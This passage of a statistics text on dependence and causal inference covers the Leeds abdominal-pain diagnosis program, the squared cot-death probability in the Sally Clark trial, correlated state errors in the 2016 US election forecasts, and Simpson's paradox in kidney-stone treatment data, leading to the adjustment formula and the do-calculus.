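Dependence between symptoms was probably not the main reason the program did worse outside Leeds. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) reported a trial in eight centres with 16,737 patients. The program's top diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases in which doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. Including patients whose diagnosis had seemed too obvious to need a computer raised the figure only to a little over 70%. The program had made the same independence assumption when it scored 91.8% in Leeds, so the assumption alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Adams and colleagues point out that the original study relied on registrars, while theirs included more junior doctors.

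The results were worse in three Scottish hospitals. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program of this kind on 6,962 cases and found an accuracy of 48% to 59%, or 56% to 62% for an amended version. Clinicians were right 65% of the time. Sutton concluded that such systems had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. About half of these patients in British hospitals have non-specific pain, so a program with 48% accuracy is no more accurate than giving everyone that diagnosis.

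Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, found the same pattern across 32 studies of various tools. They measured accuracy by the odds of a positive result in a patient with the disease, divided by the odds in a patient without it. This ratio was about eight times as high for tools tested where they were developed as for tools tested at an independent centre, and three times as high when developers evaluated their own tool as when others did.

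Hasman's account suggests two reasons why the numbers in the formula were wrong. Family doctors refer different mixes of patients to different hospitals, which changes the prior probabilities P(D). Doctors in different places also used the same words for different things, which changes P(F | D). A hospital can replace the priors by counting its own diagnoses, but correcting the other 210 numbers requires a new survey of patients or training the doctors to use each term as the Leeds team did.

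How much doctors improved is a separate question from how accurate the program was. In the multicentre trial, the first doctor to see a patient was right 45.6% of the time before the system was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. In the hospitals that tested the system's parts separately, a structured paper form for recording findings raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7% without a computer, and adding the computer raised it to 64.8%. More than half the gain therefore came with the form. Doctors in Leeds had also improved while de Dombal's team was studying them, and fell back towards their earlier accuracy when the study ended. Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be at least 100 times as cost-effective as a computer tool.

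Few hospitals kept using the program. In *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) found that, of seven health districts in north-west England that had introduced such a system in 1987, only two still used it routinely after a year. Hasman blames the five minutes it took per patient, which was too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. These programs are now obsolete, and current work on computer diagnosis relies mainly on large language models, which can read a written case history directly.

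## Multiplying probabilities that share a cause: the Sally Clark trial and the 2016 US election forecasts

Multiplying the probabilities of unlikely events that share a cause makes the combination look rarer than it is. An expert witness did this at Sally Clark's murder trial in England in 1999, when he put the chance of two natural cot deaths in one family at 1 in 73 million. A milder form of the mistake led some forecasters to give Hillary Clinton a 98% to 99% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election.

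### Squaring 1 in 8,543

Sally Clark's son Christopher died at 11 weeks in December 1996, and her son Harry died at eight weeks in January 1998. Prosecutors charged Clark, a solicitor in Cheshire, with murdering both. They relied mainly on injuries that a pathologist reported finding, many of which the defence disputed. The paediatrician Roy Meadow, a prosecution witness, also testified about how rarely two babies in one family die of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), the label doctors use when a baby dies suddenly and a full investigation finds no cause.

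Meadow took his figures from a study of about 470,000 births in five regions of England. The study identified three risk factors: a smoker in the household, no earned income, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. SIDS killed 1 baby in 1,303 overall, 1 in 214 in families with all three factors, and 1 in 8,543 in families with none, such as the Clarks. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), Meadow told the jury to multiply 1 in 8,543 by itself, which gives 1 in 73 million, and said that two such deaths would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. He compared this to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National horse race and winning four years running. The jury convicted Clark by ten votes to two.

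For a family with known risk factors R, the chance of two SIDS deaths is

P(first, second | R) = P(first | R) × P(second | first, R).

Squaring replaces the last term with P(second | R). This is correct only if the deaths are independent given R, meaning that among families with none of the three factors, those that have already lost a baby face the same risk as the others.

The statistician Philip Dawid, whose 1979 paper set out the rules of conditional independence, explained why this is unlikely in a statement for Clark's appeal (*Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*). Babies in one family share genes and surroundings, and the study could not measure all of these. A first death makes it more likely that the family has a hidden predisposition, which raises the risk to the next baby.

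Suppose that 5% of families with no recorded risk factors have such a predisposition, and that these families account for half of the group's SIDS deaths. Their babies then have a 1 in 854 risk of SIDS, ten times the group's average. After one death, the chance that a family is predisposed rises from 5% to 50%, and the next baby's risk rises from 1 in 8,543 to about 1 in 1,600. The chance of two deaths is therefore about 1 in 14 million. Conditioning on the three recorded factors removes only part of the association between the deaths, just as conditioning on the coin's unreliable label removed only part of the association between the flips.

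If the deaths are independent given a family's true risk q, then

P(two deaths) = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

Squaring the average leaves out the variance, so the answer is too low whenever families differ in risk.

Doctors and statisticians objected soon after the trial. Watkins (2000) called the conviction unsafe in a *BMJ* editorial, *Conviction by mathematical error?*. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) stated that squaring would be valid only if SIDS cases arose independently within families, and that Meadow had given no evidence that they did. It added that unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death much more likely, so the error was probably very large and worked against Clark. The study had warned that its figures ignored other factors that might run in families. The jury never saw that warning, though one of the study's editors, a pathologist,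 objected to the squaring at the trial.

### Dependence and the base rate

Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, put the probability of two SIDS deaths in one family at about 1 in 130,000, more than 500 times as high as Meadow's figure. She multiplied the general rate of 1 in 1,303 for the first death by 1 in 100 for the second. She rounded the second figure from an estimate by the mathematician Ray Hill that siblings of SIDS victims face 10 to 22 times the average risk.

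Dependence accounts for only part of the difference, because Joyce also changed the base rate.

| Risk to the first baby | Risk to the second, after a first death | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,543 | 1 in 8,543 (independent) | 1 in 73 million |
| 1 in 8,543 | 1 in 656 (13 times as high) | 1 in 5.6 million |
| 1 in 8,543 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 854,000 |
| 1 in 1,303 | 1 in 1,303 (independent) | 1 in 1.7 million |
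| 1 in 1,303 | 1 in 100 (13 times as high) | 1 in 130,000 |

Using the general rate for both babies multiplies Meadow's figure by 43, while still treating the deaths as independent. Raising the second baby's risk from 1 in 1,303 to 1 in 100 multiplies it by a further 13. The 85-fold increase in the third row comes only partly from dependence. It also includes part of the general base rate, because the 1 in 100 risk describes average families, many of which, unlike the Clarks, have a smoker or no earned income.

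The lower base rate, 1 in 8,543, fits the Clarks better but is also uncertain. Dawid did not have the underlying counts, so he guessed plausible ones, including four SIDS deaths in families without the risk factors. On those counts, the true rate could easily be about three times as high. Squaring that higher rate gives about 1 in 9 million, even if the deaths are independent. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) added that the researchers had chosen the three factors and calculated the rates from the same data, which can bias the rates.

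### How much a first death raises the risk

Some of the association between siblings' deaths comes from the three known risk factors, which Meadow had already taken into account. Campbell, Hall and colleagues (2008), in *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)*, calculated the size of this effect by assuming that deaths are independent given the number of risk factors. Under this assumption, the risk to the next baby across all families that had lost one was 1 in 679, about twice the general rate, because these families are more likely to have the risk factors. A raised risk in the whole population therefore does not by itself refute the conditional independence that Meadow needed to assume.

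The researchers compared their model with data from a British programme that supports families after a cot death. Among 6,373 babies there were 18 second SIDS deaths. The model predicted 14, with a 95% range of 7 to 21, so the observed number is consistent with conditional independence. But the researchers didn't know the families' risk factors and assumed that these were much more common than in the original study. At a risk of 1 in 679, the model would have predicted about nine deaths.

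A more direct test is a Danish study, *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died* (Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues, 2023), which followed 2,384 siblings of SIDS victims. Eight of them died of SIDS, a rate about 4.3 times that among other babies. Adjusting for the mother's age and education reduced the ratio to 3.5 (95% interval 1.75 to 7). The researchers could not adjust for smoking or sleeping position, so these may explain some of the remaining excess. If the ratio of 3.5 held in families like the Clarks, the chance of two SIDS deaths would be about 1 in 21 million.

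Other estimates are higher, but they often count different things. Medical Xpress (2020) reported British data in which nearly 4 babies per 1,000 died suddenly after an earlier sudden death in the family, more than ten times the general rate of unexplained infant deaths. In some of those families, though, the first death had a medical cause or was probably a murder. The Folbigg Inquiry's *Recurrence* (2019), a review for an Australian inquiry into another mother's convictions, describes decades of such disagreements. Hill later lowered his estimate to between five and ten times. The rate is hard to estimate partly because a parent who kills two babies without being caught adds two related deaths to the SIDS records.

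### Double SIDS compared with double murder

Even a correct figure for the probability of two SIDS deaths would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Some newspapers reported the figure given at trial as if it were, a mistake known as the *prosecutor's fallacy*. Two babies had died, and any explanation for that was very unlikely beforehand, so the jury needed to know how likely double SIDS was compared with double murder.

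Dawid illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose two SIDS deaths occur in 1 family in 5 million and two murders in 1 in 15 million. Among 150 million families like the Clarks, 30 would lose two babies to SIDS and 10 to murder. Without other evidence, the probability of SIDS for a family that has lost two babies is 30/40, or 75%. If the medical findings were five times as likely after murder as after SIDS, the odds would become 5 to 3 in favour of murder, a probability of 62.5%.

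Joyce made the same comparison with rough real figures. About 30 mothers a year in England and Wales kill a baby, out of 650,000 births. Joyce assumed that double murders were a tenth as common as single ones, or about 1 in 217,000, and concluded that the babies were more likely to have died of SIDS. If 1 in 73 million had been the right figure for double SIDS, the same calculation would have made murder over 300 times as likely as SIDS. The false independence assumption can therefore reverse the conclusion even when someone makes the comparison correctly.

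*Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (Sesardic 2007), a philosopher's defence of Meadow, argues that the Royal Statistical Society went beyond its expertise, because whether SIDS deaths are independent is an empirical question for paediatrics. Several leading specialists, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, thought the risk to later siblings was probably no higher than usual. Parents who have lost one baby may also take more care of the next. Sesardic concludes from earlier studies that a first death raises the risk at most fourfold, which gives a probability of 1 in 18 million for two SIDS deaths in a family like the Clarks.

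The later Danish result supports Sesardic on the size of the effect, since a fourfold error is smaller than the Society's wording suggested. It also supports the Society on the direction of the effect. The four studies whose estimates Sesardic lists all found a higher risk among siblings, by factors of 1.9 to 6, so any extra care by parents evidently does not cancel out the risk factors siblings share. The Society was also right that someone who multiplies probabilities in court should give evidence of independence. Meadow gave the jury none, although he had published the view that SIDS does not recur in families.

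Sesardic argues more convincingly that repeat murders aren't independent either, because a baby whose parent has already killed a sibling is in unusual danger. Squaring the murder rate would therefore make double murder look far too rare. Dawid had squared it, getting about 1 in 2 billion, but only to show how absurd the method was. He called the argument spurious.

Sesardic then estimates that double murder is about 25 times as likely as double SIDS before considering the medical evidence. This assumes that a tenth of recorded SIDS deaths are hidden murders, that SIDS deaths are independent, and that a parent who has killed one baby has a 10% chance of killing the next. If a first SIDS death instead raises the risk of a second fourfold, the ratio falls to about six. The 10% comes from Joyce, who considered it almost certainly too high. Hill had estimated 0.8%, which Sesardic rejects partly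 because it came from families who volunteered for a study. With Hill's figure and the fourfold rise, double SIDS becomes about twice as likely as double murder. The comparison depends on the chance of a second murder, which nobody has measured, so these statistics can't support a strong presumption either way.

### How the appeals ended

Clark lost her first appeal in October 2000. The judges accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure did not help decide whether two deaths that had already happened were natural, but they considered the rest of the case overwhelming. They noted that the trial judge had told the jury that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics".

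The Court of Appeal quashed both convictions in January 2003, mainly because the pathologist had not disclosed tests that found bacteria in the fluid around Harry's brain and spine. One expert thought that an infection had probably killed him. The judges heard only brief argument about the statistics. They wrote that the figure probably overstated the rarity of two such deaths very considerably, may have had a major effect on the jury, and would in all probability have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal. They added that if the figure were correct, the programme for families who had lost a baby would be guarding against a negligible risk.

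### Three states and one election

Clark's trial turned on two deaths in one household. A US presidential election depends on results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, most of which give all their electoral votes to the local winner. Donald Trump won in 2016 partly by taking Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where Clinton had led in the polls. The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight had given him a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. If the three results were independent, his chance of winning all of them was

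0.211 × 0.230 × 0.165 = 0.008,

or 1 in 125. FiveThirtyEight didn't make this calculation, because its model treated results in similar states as related.

The three separate probabilities do not determine the chance of winning all three, but they do limit it. For any events with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all of them) ≤ the smallest of the p's.

The upper limit holds because Trump could not be more likely to win all three states than to win Wisconsin. The probability of winning all three would equal that limit if every outcome in which he won Wisconsin also gave him the other two. His probability of winning at least one of the states can't be lower than the largest of the three probabilities or higher than their sum.

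| | All three states | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0% | 23.0% |
| Independent | 0.8% | 49% |
| Fully dependent | 16.5% | 23.0% |
| Highest possible | 16.5% | 60.6% |

If two babies each face a risk of 1 in 8,543, the same rule allows a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 1 in 8,543. Independence gives one value in that range, and assuming it requires a reason.

In *Epic Fail?*, published in the magazine *Chance*, the statistician Arnold Barnett estimated where in the range Trump's chance lay. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had voted for the same candidate in 10 of the previous 12 elections. Combined with FiveThirtyEight's chances for each state, this gives Trump an 11.4% chance of winning both, compared with 3.8% under independence. Michigan had voted with the other two whenever they agreed, so the chance of winning all three is also about 11%. The estimate is rough, since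 the same method would give 7% if Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had agreed in nine elections and 16% if they had agreed in 11, but all of these figures are many times the 0.8% chance of winning all three under independence.

Dependence raises the chance of some combinations and lowers the chance of others. Trump won 260 electoral votes elsewhere and needed only one of these three states to reach a majority. Positive dependence among them makes winning at least one less likely, and Barnett put that chance at about a third, compared with 49% under independence. But Trump also had to win other close states, such as Florida and North Carolina, and polls that overstated Clinton's support everywhere would have understated his chances in all of them at once.

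### An error that every poll shares

A poll of 1,000 people estimates a candidate's lead with a standard error of about three percentage points because it reaches only some voters. If this were the only error, averaging 25 such polls would reduce it to about 0.6 points. But pollsters may all miss the same kind of voter or misjudge who will turn out. If the polls share an error with a standard deviation of two points, the error of their average still has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Adding more polls would hardly reduce it, and close agreement among polls doesn't show that the shared error is small.

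The shared error is a common cause of the mistakes in every state. Suppose that in one election out of four the polls miss a large number of Trump's supporters, and that he then has a 60% chance in each of three states, compared with 1 in 15 otherwise. His chance in each state is 20% overall. If the results are independent given whether the polls miss these supporters, his chance of winning all three states is 5.4%, nearly seven times the 0.8% that comes from multiplying the three 20% chances together. Once he wins one state, the probability that the polls missed these supporters rises from 25% to 75%, and his chance in another state rises from 20% to 47%. The calculation is the same as for the predisposed families, except that the vote count eventually shows whether the shared cause was present.

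Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) reported that almost all the polls in swing states overstated Clinton's support, by two to six percent. In its hypothetical example, Clinton led a state by about 3.5 points and a model gave her a 99% chance of winning it. Correcting for a 4-point error would have cut that to 37%. No forecaster could have made this correction beforehand, because nobody knew which way the polls would be wrong. Allowing for an unknown error that is equally likely in either direction moves a forecast towards 50%, but not past it.

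### Why the forecasts were 99% and 71%

Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who ran a forecasting website, included a shared error in his model but made it very small. Two days before the election, *All estimates point toward HRC&gt;50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016) described the method. He calculated each candidate's chance in every state from that state's polls, then combined these chances as though the states were independent. From the result he worked out that all the polls would have to move 2.6 points in the same direction to produce a tie. Finally, he chose how large an error to expect in that margin.

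Wang assumed a shared polling error of less than one point, which gave Clinton a 98% to 99% chance of winning. He reported that an error of 1.1 points would lower this to 95%, and that matching FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty would require an error of about five points, which he thought was unprecedented. He based his assumption partly on the previous six presidential elections, in which his measure of the error had averaged 0.6 points. Those elections had hundreds of polls but provided only six observations of the shared error, too few to rule out a much larger one.

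FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71% chance on election day. Its model allowed for larger errors and for similar states to depart from their polls together. Wang thought the model's many parameters added unnecessary uncertainty. FiveThirtyEight also did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check exactly where the 71% came from. Wang thought the difference between 91% and 99% hardly mattered because the race was "basically settled" at either figure. He advised readers to put their effort into Senate and House campaigns instead.

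Wang later called it a mistake to assume such a small error. In a letter on his website, the Princeton Election Consortium, he explained that he had set the value in spring 2016, when it did not seem critical, and that the actual shared error was about two points. Allowing for two points would have given Clinton a 68% chance. But the letter's calculation started from a lead of 1.1 points and a forecast of 93% on election eve, not the earlier 2.6 points and 98% to 99%. With the 2.6-point lead, Wang's formula and a two-point error give about 86%, so the drop to 68% reflects a smaller lead as well as a larger allowance for error.

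In *Election forecasting updating error*, the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a similar mistake in a forecast that he and a colleague updated as results came in. Their model allowed errors in the state forecasts to be correlated, though perhaps not strongly enough. But when they added estimates from early-voting tallies, they treated the errors in those estimates as unrelated across states. The tallies therefore seemed to confirm the polls many times over, and the forecast wrongly came close to 100% for Clinton.

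Ignoring dependence doesn't always produce an extreme forecast. Barnett also took state polling averages from Real Clear Politics and simulated the election treating the states as independent. Trump won 29% of the simulations, almost exactly FiveThirtyEight's figure, because these averages put the two candidates nearly level in electoral votes. So a moderate forecast isn't evidence that its author handled the shared error well.

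### What one result can show

Trump's victory does not show whether FiveThirtyEight's 71% for Clinton was right. Events with a 29% chance happen often, so the forecast could have been right, but a forecast of 50%, or even 10%, for Clinton would have given the actual result a higher probability.

One result can still count heavily against a very confident forecast. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28.6% chance of winning, while Wang's figures from two days earlier gave him 1% to 2%. Trump's victory was 14 to 29 times as likely on FiveThirtyEight's forecast, or about four times as likely using Wang's later figure of 93% for Clinton. A Clinton victory would have been much weaker evidence, favouring a 99% forecast of her winning over a 71% forecast by a factor of only 1.4. The most confident forecasters could therefore have been overconfident for several elections before anyone had good evidence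 of it.

A single polling error can make a forecaster wrong in several states at once, so 50 state results provide much less evidence than 50 independent tests would. Checking whether candidates given a 70% chance win about 70% of the time takes many separate elections. The size of the polling error is more informative than who won. The two-point error was more than twice what Wang had allowed for, and it would have been just as large if Clinton had narrowly won.

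## Choosing what to adjust for: two treatments for kidney stones

Doctors who compare two treatments can sometimes observe the common cause and adjust for it, whereas election forecasters in 2016 could not observe the polling error that the states shared. Between 1972 and 1985, surgeons in a group of London hospitals removed kidney stones either by open surgery or through a small puncture. The puncture method succeeded more often overall, but open surgery succeeded more often with both small and large stones. A doctor can't tell which comparison to act on without knowing how the surgeons chose the operation.

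### A reversal in 700 patients

In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) counted a treatment as successful if, three months later, the stones had gone or shrunk to less than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%) and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation, in 289 of 350 (83%). The keyhole operation also cost about half as much, £1,861 against £3,500. *Confounding*, an essay on the computer scientist Léon Bottou's website, breaks the results down by stone size.

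| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole operation | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Each overall rate is an average of the rates for small and large stones, weighted by how many patients had each. Surgeons tried to avoid open surgery except for very large stones, so 75% of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the keyhole patients. Under either operation, the success rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower for large stones than for small ones, while the two operations differed by only four to six points for stones of the same size. The keyhole operation therefore had a higher overall success rate, despite a lower rate for each size of stone, because more of its patients had small stones.

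Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. The Florida death-sentence figures, broken down by the victim's race, are another example. Pearl (2013) reports in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described, around 1900, associations that vanish when the data are split into groups, and that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel published the first full reversal in 1934.

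### Setting the treatment instead of observing it

P(success | surgery) is the success rate among patients whom surgeons selected for open surgery. A patient choosing an operation needs P(success | do(surgery)), the success rate if everyone had open surgery.

The causal graph has three arrows: size → operation, size → success and operation → success. Its factorisation is

P(size) × P(operation | size) × P(success | operation, size).

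An intervention replaces the surgeons' way of choosing, so the middle term drops out and the other two stay as they were. With X for the operation, Y for success and Z for size, adding up over the sizes gives the *adjustment formula*:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The ordinary conditional probability is almost the same sum:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x).

The ordinary rate and the adjusted rate differ only in their weights. The ordinary rate weights each stone size by its share among patients who had that operation, while the adjustment formula weights it by its share among all patients. If surgeons had chosen operations without regard to size, P(z | x) would equal P(z) and the two rates would be equal.

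Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% large ones, so

P(success | do(surgery)) = 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833,

P(success | do(keyhole)) = 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779.

Adjusting for stone size moves open surgery from 4.6 percentage points behind to 5.4 points ahead. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) expresses the same change on a correlation scale, from −0.057 to 0.068. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) also reweights the data by the overall shares of the two stone sizes and finds open surgery ahead.

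These percentages apply to a population with this mix of stones. A hospital that sees mostly large ones should use its own shares in the formula. Both success rates will be lower, but surgery will still be ahead. By the same formula, a mixed policy of surgery for large stones and the keyhole operation for small ones would succeed in about 80% of cases.

All of these predictions assume that the success rate for a given operation and stone size would stay the same if hospitals changed how they chose operations. Bottou's essay calls this an assumption of invariance. It could fail if, for example, surgeons who seldom performed open surgery lost their skill at it.

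A higher success rate isn't enough to decide which operation to offer, either. If costs did not depend on stone size, giving everyone surgery instead of the keyhole operation would cost about £30,000 for each additional success. Charig and colleagues preferred a third treatment, which breaks up stones with shock waves from outside the body. It succeeded in 92% of 328 patients and cost £1,789. But that 92% is unadjusted, like the 83% for the keyhole operation, and easier cases might explain part of it too.

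### The independence behind the formula

The formula takes success rates from patients whom surgeons selected for each operation and applies them to everyone with the same size of stone. This is valid only under a conditional independence assumption, which we can state directly in the *potential outcomes* framework. Every patient has two potential outcomes, Y(surgery) and Y(keyhole), the results the patient would have with each operation. The effect of the choice on that patient is the difference between them, which nobody can observe because each patient has only one of the operations.

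*Ignorability* given Z is the assumption that, for each treatment x,

Y(x) ⟂ X | Z.

Among patients with large stones, for example, those who had surgery would have done as well with the keyhole operation as the patients who actually had it. Under ignorability,

P(Y(x) = y) = Σ_z P(Y(x) = y | z) P(z)

= Σ_z P(Y(x) = y | x, z) P(z)

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The first line averages over stone sizes. The second uses ignorability to add x to the condition, and the third uses the fact that a patient who receives x has the outcome Y(x). The last line is the adjustment formula again.

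In a randomised trial, a coin toss makes treatment independent of both potential outcomes without conditioning on any other variable. The London surgeons did not assign treatments at random, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that patients in these data who received different treatments can be very different. The study's records can't confirm ignorability, because they contain only one of each patient's two potential outcomes.

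The *back-door criterion* derives the same independence from a causal graph. A set of variables Z is a valid adjustment set for the effect of X on Y if

1. no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X.

A path between X and Y with an arrow into X is called a "back door" because it can carry an association that isn't an effect of X. In the kidney stone graph, the only such path is operation ← size → success. Adjusting for size blocks this path, and size is not an effect of the operation, so adjusting for size is enough.

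Often, more than one adjustment set satisfies the criterion. Shalizi (2015), in *Graphical Causal Models*, discusses whether brushing one's teeth prevents heart disease. In Shalizi's graph, brushing reduces gum disease, which reduces inflammation, which reduces heart disease. Health-conscious people brush more, exercise more, and eat less fat and red meat. Researchers could block both back-door paths, through exercise and through diet, by holding health consciousness fixed, but it is hard to measure. Holding exercise and diet fixed works equally well in this graph, even though neither influences how often people brush.

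Adjustment also requires *positivity*. Every kind of patient in the population must have some chance of receiving each treatment:

0 < P(surgery | z) < 1 for every z that occurs.

Eighty patients with large stones had keyhole surgery. If surgeons had used open surgery for every large stone, nobody would have observed the keyhole success rate for large stones, which the formula requires. Positivity becomes harder to satisfy as the adjustment set grows. Ten yes-or-no variables divide patients into 1,024 groups, more than the 700 patients in this comparison, so many groups would contain no patients or only patients who had the same operation. The analyst then has to estimate the missing success rates with a statistical model, and the answer depends partly on that model.

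### The same figures with a different third variable

Suppose the table came from a trial in which researchers gave drug A to 350 randomly chosen patients and drug B to another 350. In the table, drug A replaces open surgery, drug B replaces the keyhole operation, and the columns for small and large stones now stand for low and high blood pressure after a month of treatment. Drug B brought blood pressure down in 270 patients and drug A in only 87.

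A new patient should take B, even though A has the higher recovery rate among patients with low blood pressure and those with high blood pressure. Because treatment was randomised, there is no back-door path to block, so the overall recovery rates of 83% for B and 78% for A are the effects of the drugs. Some of B's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure, and comparing patients with equal blood pressure leaves that benefit out. Applying the adjustment formula to this table would give 83% for A and 78% for B, and so lead to choosing the worse drug.

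Lindley and Novick's *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1979) makes this argument with a table of 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment. Overall, 50% of treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of controls. Among men, however, 60% of treated patients and 70% of controls recovered, and among women, 20% and 30%. Men recovered more often than women with or without the treatment, and 30 of the 40 treated patients were men, compared with 10 of the 40 controls. Someone who trusted both the overall and the within-sex comparisons would have to give the treatment to patients whose sex was unknown and withhold it from patients whose sex was known.

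Lindley and Novick then kept the numbers and replaced the patients with plants. A white variety has a high yield in 50% of cases and a black variety in 40%, but the black variety does better among both tall and short plants. A farmer should plant the white variety, because more white plants grow tall and tall plants yield more. The figures don't show how a white plant would do if someone forced it to grow tall, but the farmer doesn't need to know that.

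They explained the difference through *exchangeability*. A new case is exchangeable with a set of old ones if swapping it with any of them wouldn't change one's probabilities. A new white plant is exchangeable with the old white plants in both height and yield, so it has the same chances they had, 75% of growing tall and 50% of a high yield. A new patient is exchangeable with earlier patients of the same sex who had the same treatment. But deciding to treat someone doesn't make them more likely to be male, so the chance of being male stays at one half. The recovery rate is therefore 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% for the treatment and 50% for the control.

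The second calculation is the adjustment formula. Lindley and Novick considered describing the difference in terms of causes but decided against it because they knew of no good mathematical definition of causation. Pearl objects that their judgements of exchangeability rested on causal knowledge, and reports that Lindley later regretted the choice. The objection seems right. Height can be treated as exchangeable among white plants because a plant's variety affects its height, whereas sex cannot be treated as exchangeable among treated patients because a treatment does not affect a patient's sex.

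Definitions of confounding that mention only associations have the same problem. In *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, part of the *BMJ* correspondence about the kidney stone data, Charig (1995) quotes a definition from Steven Julious and Mark Mullee. They say confounding occurs when exposure and outcome are both strongly associated with a third variable. Stone size meets that definition, but so do the height of the plants and the blood pressure in the drug trial.

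Timing isn't a reliable guide either. Lindley and Novick advised considering only factors that exist before the treatment. Pearl shows that it can be wrong to adjust for a pre-treatment variable, if it is a collider, and right to adjust for a later one. Suppose wealth influences which operation patients choose and what they eat while recovering, and their diet affects the outcome. Diet comes after the operation, but the operation doesn't affect it, and adjusting for it blocks the path operation ← wealth → diet → success.

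The graphs for these stories can all produce the same table, so an analyst cannot use a statistical test on the three variables to decide whether to adjust. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) illustrates this with another table, in which one treatment trails by 54% to 56% overall but leads by 50% to 25% in one subgroup and 90% to 80% in the other. If the subgroup is a common cause, adjustment puts that treatment 20 points ahead. The paper also shows that a Bayesian analysis without the do notation reaches the same answer, provided its model includes the same causal assumptions.

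### Why the reversal seems impossible

Most people feel that a drug can't be bad for men, bad for women and good for people in general. Pearl proves that they are right about the drug's *effects*. If an action raises the probability of an outcome in every subgroup, and doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups, it raises the probability in the whole population. This is because the overall probability, with or without the action, is an average over the subgroups with the same weights P(z), so raising the probability in every subgroup raises the average. The theorem doesn't apply to the plants because choosing the white variety changes the proportion of tall plants.

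Pearl concludes that people find the reversal paradoxical because they read the table's associations as effects, and that causal graphs have resolved the paradox. To convince doubters, Pearl proposes a game in which one player simulates data from a hidden set of numbers and tells the second player only the causal story. That player uses the back-door criterion to predict whether the overall or the subgroup comparison is right. The players then check the answer with a simulated randomised trial.

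The player who guesses will always win, but only because the story is true by construction, whereas doctors have to argue about whether their own graph is true. Pearl acknowledges that in some graphs neither comparison gives the effect, because another back-door path stays open. He also acknowledges that adjusting for each further variable can reverse the result again. In a hypothetical example, students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades than nonsmokers of the same age and parental income.

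### Good predictors and good adjustment sets

The variables that best predict an outcome are often the wrong ones to adjust for. In the graph for brushing, the Markov blanket of heart disease consists of inflammation, exercise and diet. Once these three are known, brushing adds nothing to the prediction, so a program that selects predictors would discard it. But brushing still affects heart disease by reducing inflammation. To estimate that effect, a researcher must adjust for exercise and diet but not for inflammation.

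Health consciousness is outside the blanket, since it doesn't help predict heart disease once the other three are known, but it is a valid adjustment set by itself. Consequences of the outcome can also be good predictors. Pain at follow-up probably means a stone remains, so a program predicting success should use it. But adjusting for pain would hide much of the difference between the operations, because an operation that clears more stones also leaves fewer patients in pain.

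We don't need to adjust for a cause of success that had no influence on the choice of operation, such as a stone's hardness if surgeons couldn't judge it beforehand. Adjusting for it would make the estimate more precise, but leaving it out would not cause bias.

### Three rules for removing do

The back-door criterion is a special case of the *do-calculus*, which Pearl (1995) introduced in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. The do-calculus has three rules for turning expressions that contain do into ordinary probabilities. Each rule permits a substitution if d-separation holds in an altered copy of the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus* describes them as rules for inserting or deleting observations, for exchanging actions with observations, and for inserting or deleting actions. In these rules, X, Y, Z and W can each be a set of variables, and X or W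 can be empty.

1. *Dropping an observation.* P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⟂ Z | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X.
2. *Replacing an action with an observation.* P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y ⟂ Z | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z.
3. *Dropping an action.* P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⟂ Z | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into Z. If some variables in Z still have descendants in W once the arrows into X are gone, those variables keep their incoming arrows.

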